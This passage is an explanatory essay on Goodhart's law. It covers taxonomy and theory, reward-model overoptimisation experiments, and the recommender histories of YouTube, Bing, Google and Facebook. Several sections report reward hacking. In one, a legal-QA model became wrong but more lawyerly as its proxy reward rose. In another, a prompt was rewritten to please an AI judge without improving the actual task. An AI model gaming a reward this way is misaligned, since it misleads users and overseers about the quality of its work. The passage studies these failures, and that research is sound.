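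Neither version explains why the pattern breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind of failure comes from noise. A video may get many clicks because it is good, because it appeared on a slow news day, or both. The most-clicked videos tend to be both better and luckier than average, so their clicks overstate their value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.

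Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a signal beyond the range in which people observed its correlation with value. Suppose longer chatbot answers in the training data are usually better because they contain more information. A reward model trained on these answers may score longer answers higher, and the chatbot may then learn to write answers far longer than any that people rated. The same failure occurs in the example of the 100 videos, where clicks track value only up to a click rate of 10%.

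In causal failure, the platform's own action breaks the link between the signal and user value. Helpful videos may attract more comments because viewers have something to say about them. If the platform adds a pop-up asking for comments, it will get more comments, but the videos will be no more helpful. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a builder who chooses windmill sites using past wind speeds and forgets that many windmills will slow the wind.

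Adversarial failure involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, creators who know that a site promotes items that get clicks can write misleading titles to have their work promoted.

One case can involve several of these failures. The five misleading videos are an extremal failure from the analyst's point of view, and an adversarial one if their makers were chasing clicks. Knowing which failures are involved is useful because the remedies differ. A platform can correct for noise by trusting high scores less. It has to collect evidence at the extremes to discover that the correlation fails there, and run an experiment to check a causal link. Gaming is harder to fix permanently because the people doing it can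 respond to each correction.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that noise hardly belongs in this classification, because any imperfect measure leaves some error and Goodhart's law is supposed to be about things going wrong unexpectedly. The mathematics gives this objection some support.

### When noise only disappoints

In the simplest model, the proxy equals value plus random noise. Suppose both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the noise is independent of value, so that good and bad videos are equally likely to be lucky. The expected value of a video with a given score is then:

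expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If value and noise have the same variance, the fraction is one half, and a video that scores 4 points above average has an expected value 2 points above average. If the noise has three times the variance of value, the same video's expected value is only 1 point above average. Either way, a company that expected 4 points will get less on average, but the fraction is never negative, so a higher score always means a higher expected value, however strongly the company selects for score.

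Even when a proxy's error depends on value, optimising the proxy need not lower expected value. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which value and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as value varies more than the error, selecting for a higher proxy keeps raising expected value. Among the top scorers, the correlation between proxy and value shrinks towards zero, so an analyst who looked only at them might call the proxy worthless even though selecting on it still raises expected value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

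### Heavy-tailed error

The result changes when errors can be enormous. Human height is light-tailed, meaning extreme values are so rare that nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and the richest people have many thousands of times the typical amount. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that level rises.

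If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, one of them is probably huge. Likewise, when a proxy is the sum of light-tailed value and independent heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score comes mostly from error and is little evidence of high value.

Suppose a million videos have values spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each video's score equals its value, except that 1,000 random videos go viral and gain another 100 points. The top 10,000 videos by score have a mean value of about 9.5. The top 1,000 are exactly the viral videos, and their mean value is about 5, the same as for a random selection.

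*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens with several types of error. The first four rows assume that error is independent of value. A power law is a common heavy-tailed distribution in which large values become rarer only gradually.

| Error in the proxy | Expected value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Normal, with normally distributed value | Keeps rising |
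| Exponential, with value confined to a fixed range | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law, with value confined to a fixed range | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law, where value has an even heavier tail | Keeps rising |
| Heaviest tail on the worst options | Can fall without limit |

When the error follows a power law and value is confined to a range, they suggest a rough limit on how selective a platform can be before it does harm. If the overall correlation between proxy and value is ρ, the platform should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. At 0.99, it is the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few behavioural signals could come close to that, yet a feed that picks a few dozen posts from 1,700 candidates is already about as selective as one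 that keeps the top 1%. The limit does not apply if the errors have lighter tails.

Independent heavy-tailed error can cancel the benefit of selection, but it leaves users no worse off than a random choice would. Selection does worse than random only if the errors favour bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of value, so a routine check would find no bias. But the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options, so the most extreme scores increasingly come from them. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, expected value falls without limit. The five misleading videos are a simpler case, because all of the error falls on options with negative value.

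Lighter tails can be worse when error depends on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case, in which large errors go with low value. Strict selection then drives value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A company would therefore need to know how the errors in its signal relate to value, as well as how large they can be.

### A marker that improved while patients died

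Medicine has a well-known case of causal failure. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. These drugs seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats a drug had reduced in a trial period, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drug (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

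Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A surrogate is a marker that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about. The paradox arises when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The extra beats were partly a sign of damaged heart muscle. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

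The original observation about extra beats and the finding that the drugs suppressed them were both correct. A larger trial that counted only heartbeats would have made doctors more confident in a harmful treatment. A larger A/B test that counts only clicks has the same weakness.

A correlation between a signal and value in past data is therefore not enough to justify optimising the signal, because it was measured before the platform began trying to raise the signal in a particular way. The company also needs evidence that the changes it uses to raise the signal raise value too. Evidence about one change may not apply to the next, since clearer titles and misleading titles can both increase clicks.

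El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender. Each item is a number, and the user is happiest with numbers near their current taste. The recommender keeps asking whether the user would like a higher or lower number and adjusts its next suggestion. But the user's taste drifts towards the numbers they have already seen, and the test used to compare recommenders underestimates this drift.

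El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how sharply they reacted to the answers. The correlation between the test score and the user's actual satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the best test score, 61,099, produced an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version for the user would have produced 56,539. The researchers do not consider so simple a model compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the top-scoring candidate can be a very bad choice even when the score correlates strongly with satisfaction across many candidates.

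### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers can test premise 4 more directly, because they control how hard they optimise. But measuring what people really think of each version takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, instead of people and treated its scores as the truth.

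The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers used it to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 chatbot for a proxy's score and checked the results against the gold model.

They did this in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling has the chatbot write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the chatbot. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot itself to score higher. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

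To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which expresses how much the distribution of answers differs from the original chatbot's. If d is the square root of this divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the losses that build up later. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested up to 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted.

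Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Ordinary independent noise cannot explain the later fall in gold scores, because it only makes gains smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, meaning that the optimised answers had moved away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

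The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. By design, the experiment also leaves out an important source of error, the gap between the gold score and what users value. The gold model imitates human raters imperfectly, and the raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. Any such gap would add to the fall that the experiment found.

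Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty had little more effect than stopping the training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could leave almost all of its answers unchanged and, very rarely, give one with an extremely high score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty, while users got no more value than before. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, value keeps growing as the penalty is relaxed.

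Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and found little sign of them. Most score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with an extreme score, but using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is evidence against the most extreme version of premise 4, at least for those models. It is only partial reassurance, because the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of value, and they think real reward models break that condition.

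### What later work adds

Newer theory addresses how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate ceiling on the improvement in true quality:

improvement ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the improvement. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data cannot support further improvement, and more optimisation only raises the risk of exploiting the proxy's errors.

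Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The labels in these experiments also came from the gold model itself, whereas a company that collects more thumbs-up clicks will get better at predicting those clicks, and any difference between them and user value will remain.

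*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal questions with a proxy reward and checking its accuracy on questions kept out of training. This experiment used answers that are actually right or wrong instead of a synthetic truth. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers on a set of 84 questions fell from 42 to 28.

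By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. Its answers to 141 questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and more legal phrasing. An index of how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. A client who judged the answers by their appearance would have thought the model had improved. This was a single training run with one reward, so it shows that a severe drop can happen, but not how often.

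Optimisation can also waste effort without doing much harm. Wahi reports that in a working product, an automatic process rewrote a model's instructions to score better with an AI judge. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its real task. Nobody had retrained the model, so a company can over-optimise just by editing a prompt.

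In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable system pursuing a fixed and imperfect goal will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, a system with random or simple behaviour is safe, and one with the right intermediate level of capability produces valuable results. They also note that most known examples of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose, have been benign. The theorem concerns systems far more powerful than a video feed, but the value of the results still rises and then falls, as in the table of 100 videos.

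Maier and colleagues argue that even if value does peak and then fall, a company cannot know in advance where the peak is, because locating it would require a mathematical description of the goal that the proxy replaces. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. For a narrower product, a company can often take the less drastic step of continuing to measure value separately while it optimises. The problem was already visible on the held-out legal questions by step 45, with nine-tenths of the training still to come.

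## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has twice changed what its recommender system optimises for, first from clicks to watch time and then towards viewers' own ratings. Each time, its staff had decided that a higher score on the existing measure no longer meant a better service. For news and science, the company also overrules viewers' ratings with judgements about accuracy.

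### Clicks from failed searches

In 2008, YouTube's first recommendations ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched these videos, according to a 2021 YouTube blog post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who had spent a decade building the recommender. Most viewing began with a search or a link from another site.

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team valued video views above everything else. Engineers used machine learning to recommend whatever would get the most clicks, and views surged. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow recalls that the team came to doubt this success because viewers were hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a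 video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then be just as disappointed by the next video.

Worse recommendations produce a higher view count until viewers give up. A viewer who finds the footage they want immediately adds one view, while a viewer who first clicks on four misleading videos adds five.

### The switch to watch time

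Goodrow wanted to recommend videos by how long people watched them. He needed six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a commentary on the investor John Doerr's account of the company. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%.

The site had as many visitors as before, and watch time rose. By May, the average was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. The fall in views was not in itself a sign of harm, since people who find the right video sooner need fewer clicks. But some creators suffered. One, whose videos Goodrow calls misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and would now have to go back to work.

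Watch time is better evidence of value than a click because the viewer has seen some of the video, whereas a click mostly reflects what the title and thumbnail promise. YouTube went further in a 2012 post for creators, writing that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier". The new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. YouTube also warned creators that neither shortening nor padding their videos would reliably help.

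By 2013, YouTube had set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, said the goal gave the technical staff a "North Star" (quoted by MediaPost). Viewers were watching a little over 4 billion hours a month in 2012, or about 130 million a day, so the goal required a more than sevenfold increase. YouTube (2017) announced that it had reached a billion hours a day the previous year. Much of the growth probably came from new users and better phones, but a company-wide target gives every team a reason to favour changes that lengthen viewing.

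### Why an hour watched was not enough

In his 2021 post, Goodrow gives his own late nights as an example of what watch time misses. He sometimes stayed up watching random videos when he could have used YouTube to learn a language or improve his cooking. Viewers may also sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes.

Critics inside and outside the company also complained that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive material, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

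The survey measure is called *valued watchtime*, and it works as follows:

1. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars.
2. It asks those who give one or two stars why they were unhappy, and those who give four or five stars what they liked, such as whether the video was inspiring or meaningful.
3. Time spent on a video counts as valued only if the viewer gives it four or five stars.
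4. A model learns from these answers to predict how other viewers would have rated the videos they watched.
5. The company keeps some answers out of the training data and compares the model's predictions with them.

Suppose viewers spend 1,000 hours on each of two videos. Viewers who would give four or five stars account for 80% of the first video's hours and 40% of the second's. Watch time ranks the videos equally, but the first has 800 valued hours and the second has 400. However, the four-star cut-off discards information. Valued watchtime would not change if every one-star experience became a three-star one.

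YouTube kept using the older signals after it added surveys. An undated YouTube fact sheet lists click-through rate as a measure of a video's appeal, average viewing time as a measure of engagement, and likes, dislikes and surveys as measures of satisfaction.

### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Nearly all the ratings in such a system are predictions. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, YouTube's parent company, describes a large, unnamed recommender that asked users to rate items they had recently consumed. Users answered about 2% of the surveys, and satisfied users were more likely to answer.

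If satisfied viewers answer surveys more often than dissatisfied ones, users look happier than they are. Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers receive a survey, and 3% of the first group and 1% of the second reply. The company gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so 75% of viewers appear satisfied when only half are. Testing a model on survey answers held out from training does not expose the error. The model could predict those answers perfectly and still be wrong about the viewers who didn't reply, because the held-out answers come from the same unrepresentative group as the training data.

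Christakopoulou and colleagues trained their model to predict who would answer as well as what they would say. They gave more weight to answers from people who seemed unlikely to reply. In the example, each good rating would stand for about 33 viewers (1/0.03) and each bad one for 100, which restores the even split. In a live A/B test, the correction reduced unsatisfying use overall, most of all among groups of users who seldom answered surveys. Unsatisfying use rose slightly in the group that answered most often.

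The correction works only as well as the model predicts who will reply. If unhappy viewers stay silent for reasons missing from its data, the bias remains. The researchers also limited the weights to keep a few answers from dominating, which makes the correction deliberately incomplete.

Predicted ratings also reintroduce behavioural signals, because the model predicts a viewer's star rating from what the company knows about the viewer and the video, much of which is past behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* finds that most methods for predicting satisfaction still depend on behavioural proxies, strong assumptions about causes, or training on past data. A prediction based on survey answers is still better grounded than raw watch time, but it can be wrong in some of the same ways.

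Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how YouTube has used such predictions. Their system takes forecasts of short-term behaviour, such as clicks and watch time, and ranks videos to increase what the company calls long-term user satisfaction. For a single objective, the score is:

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

P(leave) is the chance that the viewer leaves the page on reaching this video. Lift is the extra long-term satisfaction the system predicts if the viewer chooses the video instead of leaving. It is the difference between those two outcomes because a viewer who leaves may still come back later through another page and watch something good.

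If a video has a 20% chance of being clicked and a 20% chance of driving the viewer away, its lift is halved. A second video with a 10% chance of being clicked and a 5% chance of driving the viewer away keeps two-thirds of its lift. If the two lifts start out equal, the second video ranks higher even though it gets half as many clicks. The 2011 recommender would have ranked the first video higher.

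In A/B tests lasting weeks, the first version raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Accounting for viewers who leave added 0.66%, with an interval from 0.60% to 0.72%. YouTube launched both. These are believable improvements in the metric, but the ranking system was trained towards the same definition of satisfaction, so the test is a weak check on that definition.

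### When satisfied viewers are wrong

Surveys cannot identify a false video that viewers enjoy and believe. Goodrow gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend those videos.

Bergen and Shaw report a similar difficulty with loyal viewers, who tend to give glowing survey answers, particularly about stars. Some of those stars make videos that worry advertisers. They cite a channel whose latest five videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes, although critics had accused the channel of promoting white supremacy. Groups of viewers have also organised mass dislikes and negative survey answers to punish videos for other reasons.

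YouTube therefore uses outside evaluators to rate information quality under published guidelines. They consider whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject needs, and the reputation of the speaker and channel. Doctors and other experts advise on specialist subjects. YouTube then uses a machine-learning model to reproduce the evaluators' judgements across the whole site. It gives news and information videos more promotion when they score higher on what it calls authoritativeness.

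A separate score identifies "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking YouTube's rules. Evaluators look for material that is inaccurate or misleading, insensitive or intolerant, or possibly harmful. YouTube demotes any video its system classifies as borderline, even if viewers like it.

YouTube began these demotions in 2019. It reports that US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels viewers didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%. It later aimed to keep views of borderline content that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. If the same share applied to watch time, that would allow up to 5 million hours in every billion.

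These ratings are another proxy, since a model predicts the opinions of evaluators who may be mistaken. Their purpose is also wider than user value, and YouTube cites its responsibility to society. A false medical claim can harm the person who believes it, but an intolerant video may mostly harm people who never watch it. Goodrow acknowledges that misinformation changes quickly and that people often disagree about what counts as misinformation, which is why YouTube demotes these videos instead of deleting them.

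### The demotion that raised watch time

In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Goodrow reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limit on such videos.

The result is evidence that a platform can sometimes improve its service without giving up engagement. YouTube's surveys and other feedback indicated that most viewers did not want borderline recommendations and that many found them upsetting. This feedback and watch time both supported the same change.

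It is weaker evidence that watch time is a good target. If the recommender had already been maximising watch time, restricting its choices could not have produced more, so it must have been falling short. Perhaps it gave too much weight to what would keep a viewer watching that evening. A lurid video might do that but make the viewer less keen to return next week. Measuring over months would reveal the loss, although Goodrow does not say whether this was the cause.

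A longer measurement period helps only with harms that eventually drive people away, and habit can keep people watching despite the harm. The result also comes without a margin of error or the number of viewers involved, and a company has an obvious reason to publicise a case in which acting responsibly benefited the company.

Goodrow adds that YouTube has not found borderline videos more engaging than others on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. These averages are weak evidence about a personalised recommender, because a video that bores nearly everyone can still be the most engaging choice for a small group, and the recommender is designed to find that group.

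### How far to trust the company's account

Most of this history comes from YouTube, and much of it from one executive describing his own decisions. Some parts are better supported. The company's 2012 explanation of the switch agrees with Goodrow's later account. YouTube and Goodrow also both acknowledged that the old recommender rewarded misleading videos, which is more credible because it is mildly embarrassing to admit.

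The claim that viewers were worse off under the click-based system is an inference. Goodrow's team saw people hopping between videos and concluded that clicks were a poor estimate of value. That is persuasive in the case of a viewer who wanted fight footage and got a man in his living room, but some of the hopping may have been ordinary browsing that people enjoyed. Neither Goodrow's interview nor his blog post gives a measure of satisfaction before and after March 2012, so the size of the loss is unknown.

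YouTube also had a financial reason to prefer watch time. Business Insider notes that longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements, and YouTube told creators in its 2012 post that longer viewing would bring more revenue. Doerr describes longer viewing, happier audiences and more advertising as a "virtuous cycle". The switch's commercial success is not evidence that viewers benefited, though they may have. The move towards surveys is somewhat better evidence of concern for viewers, since discounting unsatisfying hours could reduce the time available for advertising.

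Lawyers tested parts of this account in a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, in which a 20-year-old woman blamed YouTube and Meta for harming her mental health. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). The woman's lawyer showed him company documents that described engagement as a priority and pointed out that his pay rose with the share price. Goodrow was speaking of the present design, whereas in 2012 the company had told creators that it favoured videos that increased viewing time.

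*YouTube-Watching Plaintiff Saw 17K Ads In 1 Year, Jury Hears* (Clough, 2026) reports that the company's data also showed the woman had seen over 17,000 advertisements in one year, or about 47 a day. In March, the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. YouTube appealed in July, according to *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026). The verdict concerns negligence towards one young user, so it does not settle whether YouTube's satisfaction scores track user value across its audience.

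### YouTube's signals in 2025 and 2026

In an early 2026 version of a help page, YouTube says its recommender has two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It doesn't define these goals by a single measure, and the signals it lists include viewing time, likes, "not interested" clicks and survey responses.

Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The weight YouTube gives each metric differs between people and changes over time for the same person. Viewing time may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. YouTube judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that the service met their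 expectations, so its definition of value includes retention.

Nobody outside the company can check these statements, because Beaupré gave no weights or test results, and a YouTube employee conducted the interview. Some recent product changes also make data on viewers' behaviour harder to interpret. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, with a heart, which removed an easy way to object. In August, it began counting a view from a video's first frame, although it still pays creators by a stricter count. Since December 2025, creators have been able to test different titles for a video, and YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, the average time people watch each time they are shown the title. A misleading title does badly on that measure if people leave at once, but it can still win if they keep watching for what it promised.

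### What outsiders have tested

Outside researchers can see what YouTube recommends more easily than whether viewers are glad they watched it. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) followed recommendations for ordinary videos and Shorts and found that both led towards videos with higher engagement, and that engagement rose much more sharply on Shorts. When an account watched every Short to the end, YouTube typically showed it an advertisement at every fifth video. The drift towards popular videos is compatible with what YouTube says about its recommendations, because satisfying videos can also be popular.

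Studies disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme content. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found YouTube narrowing political recommendations, especially for right-leaning users, and another study that found little evidence of a path to radical videos. An audit of German political topics found that successive recommendations moved towards mainstream videos and happier ones. These results are relevant to whether the quality ratings work, but not to whether viewers value the videos they are shown.

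Regret comes closer to measuring whether people valued their time. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week. An app captured their screens every five seconds, and each evening the participants marked the sessions they regretted. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots by activity. On social media apps, people were most likely to regret looking at recommended content and comments. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. They regretted sessions that departed from their plans slightly more than sessions that didn't.

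This supports Goodrow's reason for distrusting watch time, but the sample is tiny and the study covers social media apps in general. It also did not randomly assign people to different feeds, so boredom or tiredness might explain both the scrolling and the regret. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) notes that the YouTube Regrets dataset, a larger collection of complaints about YouTube itself, is available only in aggregate and without user profiles. Researchers therefore cannot use it to trace a regretted recommendation back to the viewing history that led to it.

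## Social feeds and search: wrong measure or commercial motive

YouTube's switch to watch time made misleading videos less rewarding and left more room for advertisements, so it made sense whether the company was thinking of its viewers or its revenue. The motive is also unclear when other platforms optimise a poor proxy for user value. They may not realise how far the proxy differs from user value, or they may know and prefer it because it makes money.

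Most of what a platform does fits both explanations. Sincere and cynical companies would both welcome a change that raises engagement and benefits users. Their motives are easier to distinguish when a change would help users but reduce engagement. A company that had only chosen the wrong measure should accept such a change once it has good evidence, while a company that prefers engagement to user value will reject or delay it.

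It also matters who knew what, and when. If staff gave warnings before a launch, or if executives said one thing in public and another in private, the company will find it harder to claim ignorance. Neither proves a motive, because a manager can hear a warning and honestly disagree with it. An executive can also avoid finding out, by not running a survey that they suspect would bring bad news, and may then stay sincerely mistaken for years.

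### Worse search results, higher revenue

People usually want a search engine to give them an answer quickly, so more activity can be a bad sign. Even so, the main long-term goals of executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, included its share of all searches and its revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant by comparison.

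If Bing had judged the experiment by these numbers, it would have kept the bug. The researchers concluded instead that the numbers were unfit for judging experiments, and they broke the query count into its parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the total number of queries depends on sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose the average user starts 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, or 20 in total. A better search engine might bring that user back 11 times and need only 1.8 queries each time. A worse one might bring them back 9 times and need 2.2. Both come to 19.8 queries, so the total doesn't show which engine is better.

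Kohavi and colleagues chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase because they assumed that satisfied users come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if users were completing their tasks, since a fall can also mean that people are giving up. They would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions but had no good way to identify tasks. Revenue could count in favour of a change as long as sessions per user did not fall.

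Sessions per user is still a behavioural signal and has some of the weaknesses of retention. It probably works better for search than for a social feed, because people tend to search when they have a question but may open a feed out of habit.

Bing's case is a clear example of a mistaken measure, since nobody had wanted worse results. It was also easy for a profit-seeking company to correct. Kohavi and colleagues compare the extra revenue to what a shop earns by raising its prices, which lasts until customers go elsewhere. They think a company should be guided by how much a customer is worth over the whole relationship, and by that standard the bug was bad for business too.

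### How Google measured what bad ads teach people

Choosing how many ads to show on a page involves a similar conflict between short-term and long-term results. Showing more ads brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, including good ones. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness*.

In an invented example, a search page with four ads gets 8 ad clicks per 100 page views, and a page with two ads gets 5. After several months, the four-ad page gets only 5.2 because its users have learned to ignore the ads. The two-ad page gets 5.6 because its users have found the ads worth reading. A company that relied on a two-week test would launch the four-ad page, which earns less in the long run.

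Running the test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the learned effect is small and seasonal changes can easily hide it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate it. The first is to end the test and show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. The second gives results while the test is still running. Each day, the researchers show the new version to a fresh random group who normally see the old one, and compare them with people who have seen the new version all along. Both groups see the same ads, so again only their past experience differs.

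These studies typically lasted about three months. People's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending largely on the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measure that quality by how relevant an ad is and how good its landing page is.

Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these long-term effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked in Google's search advertising group, report that this was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no figure for the gain. Their measure of satisfaction is also narrow, since someone who never looks at an ad may still be happy with Google's search results.

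Both search companies found that a short-term signal had misled them, and both had a commercial reason to correct the mistake. Their decisions are therefore little evidence of what either would do if a better service meant lower long-term profits.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would change the News Feed, the site's main ranked list of posts, to encourage more interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

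Facebook also had a business reason for the change, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, an employee gave both an ethical reason for the change and a business one: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

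Facebook measured the change's success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

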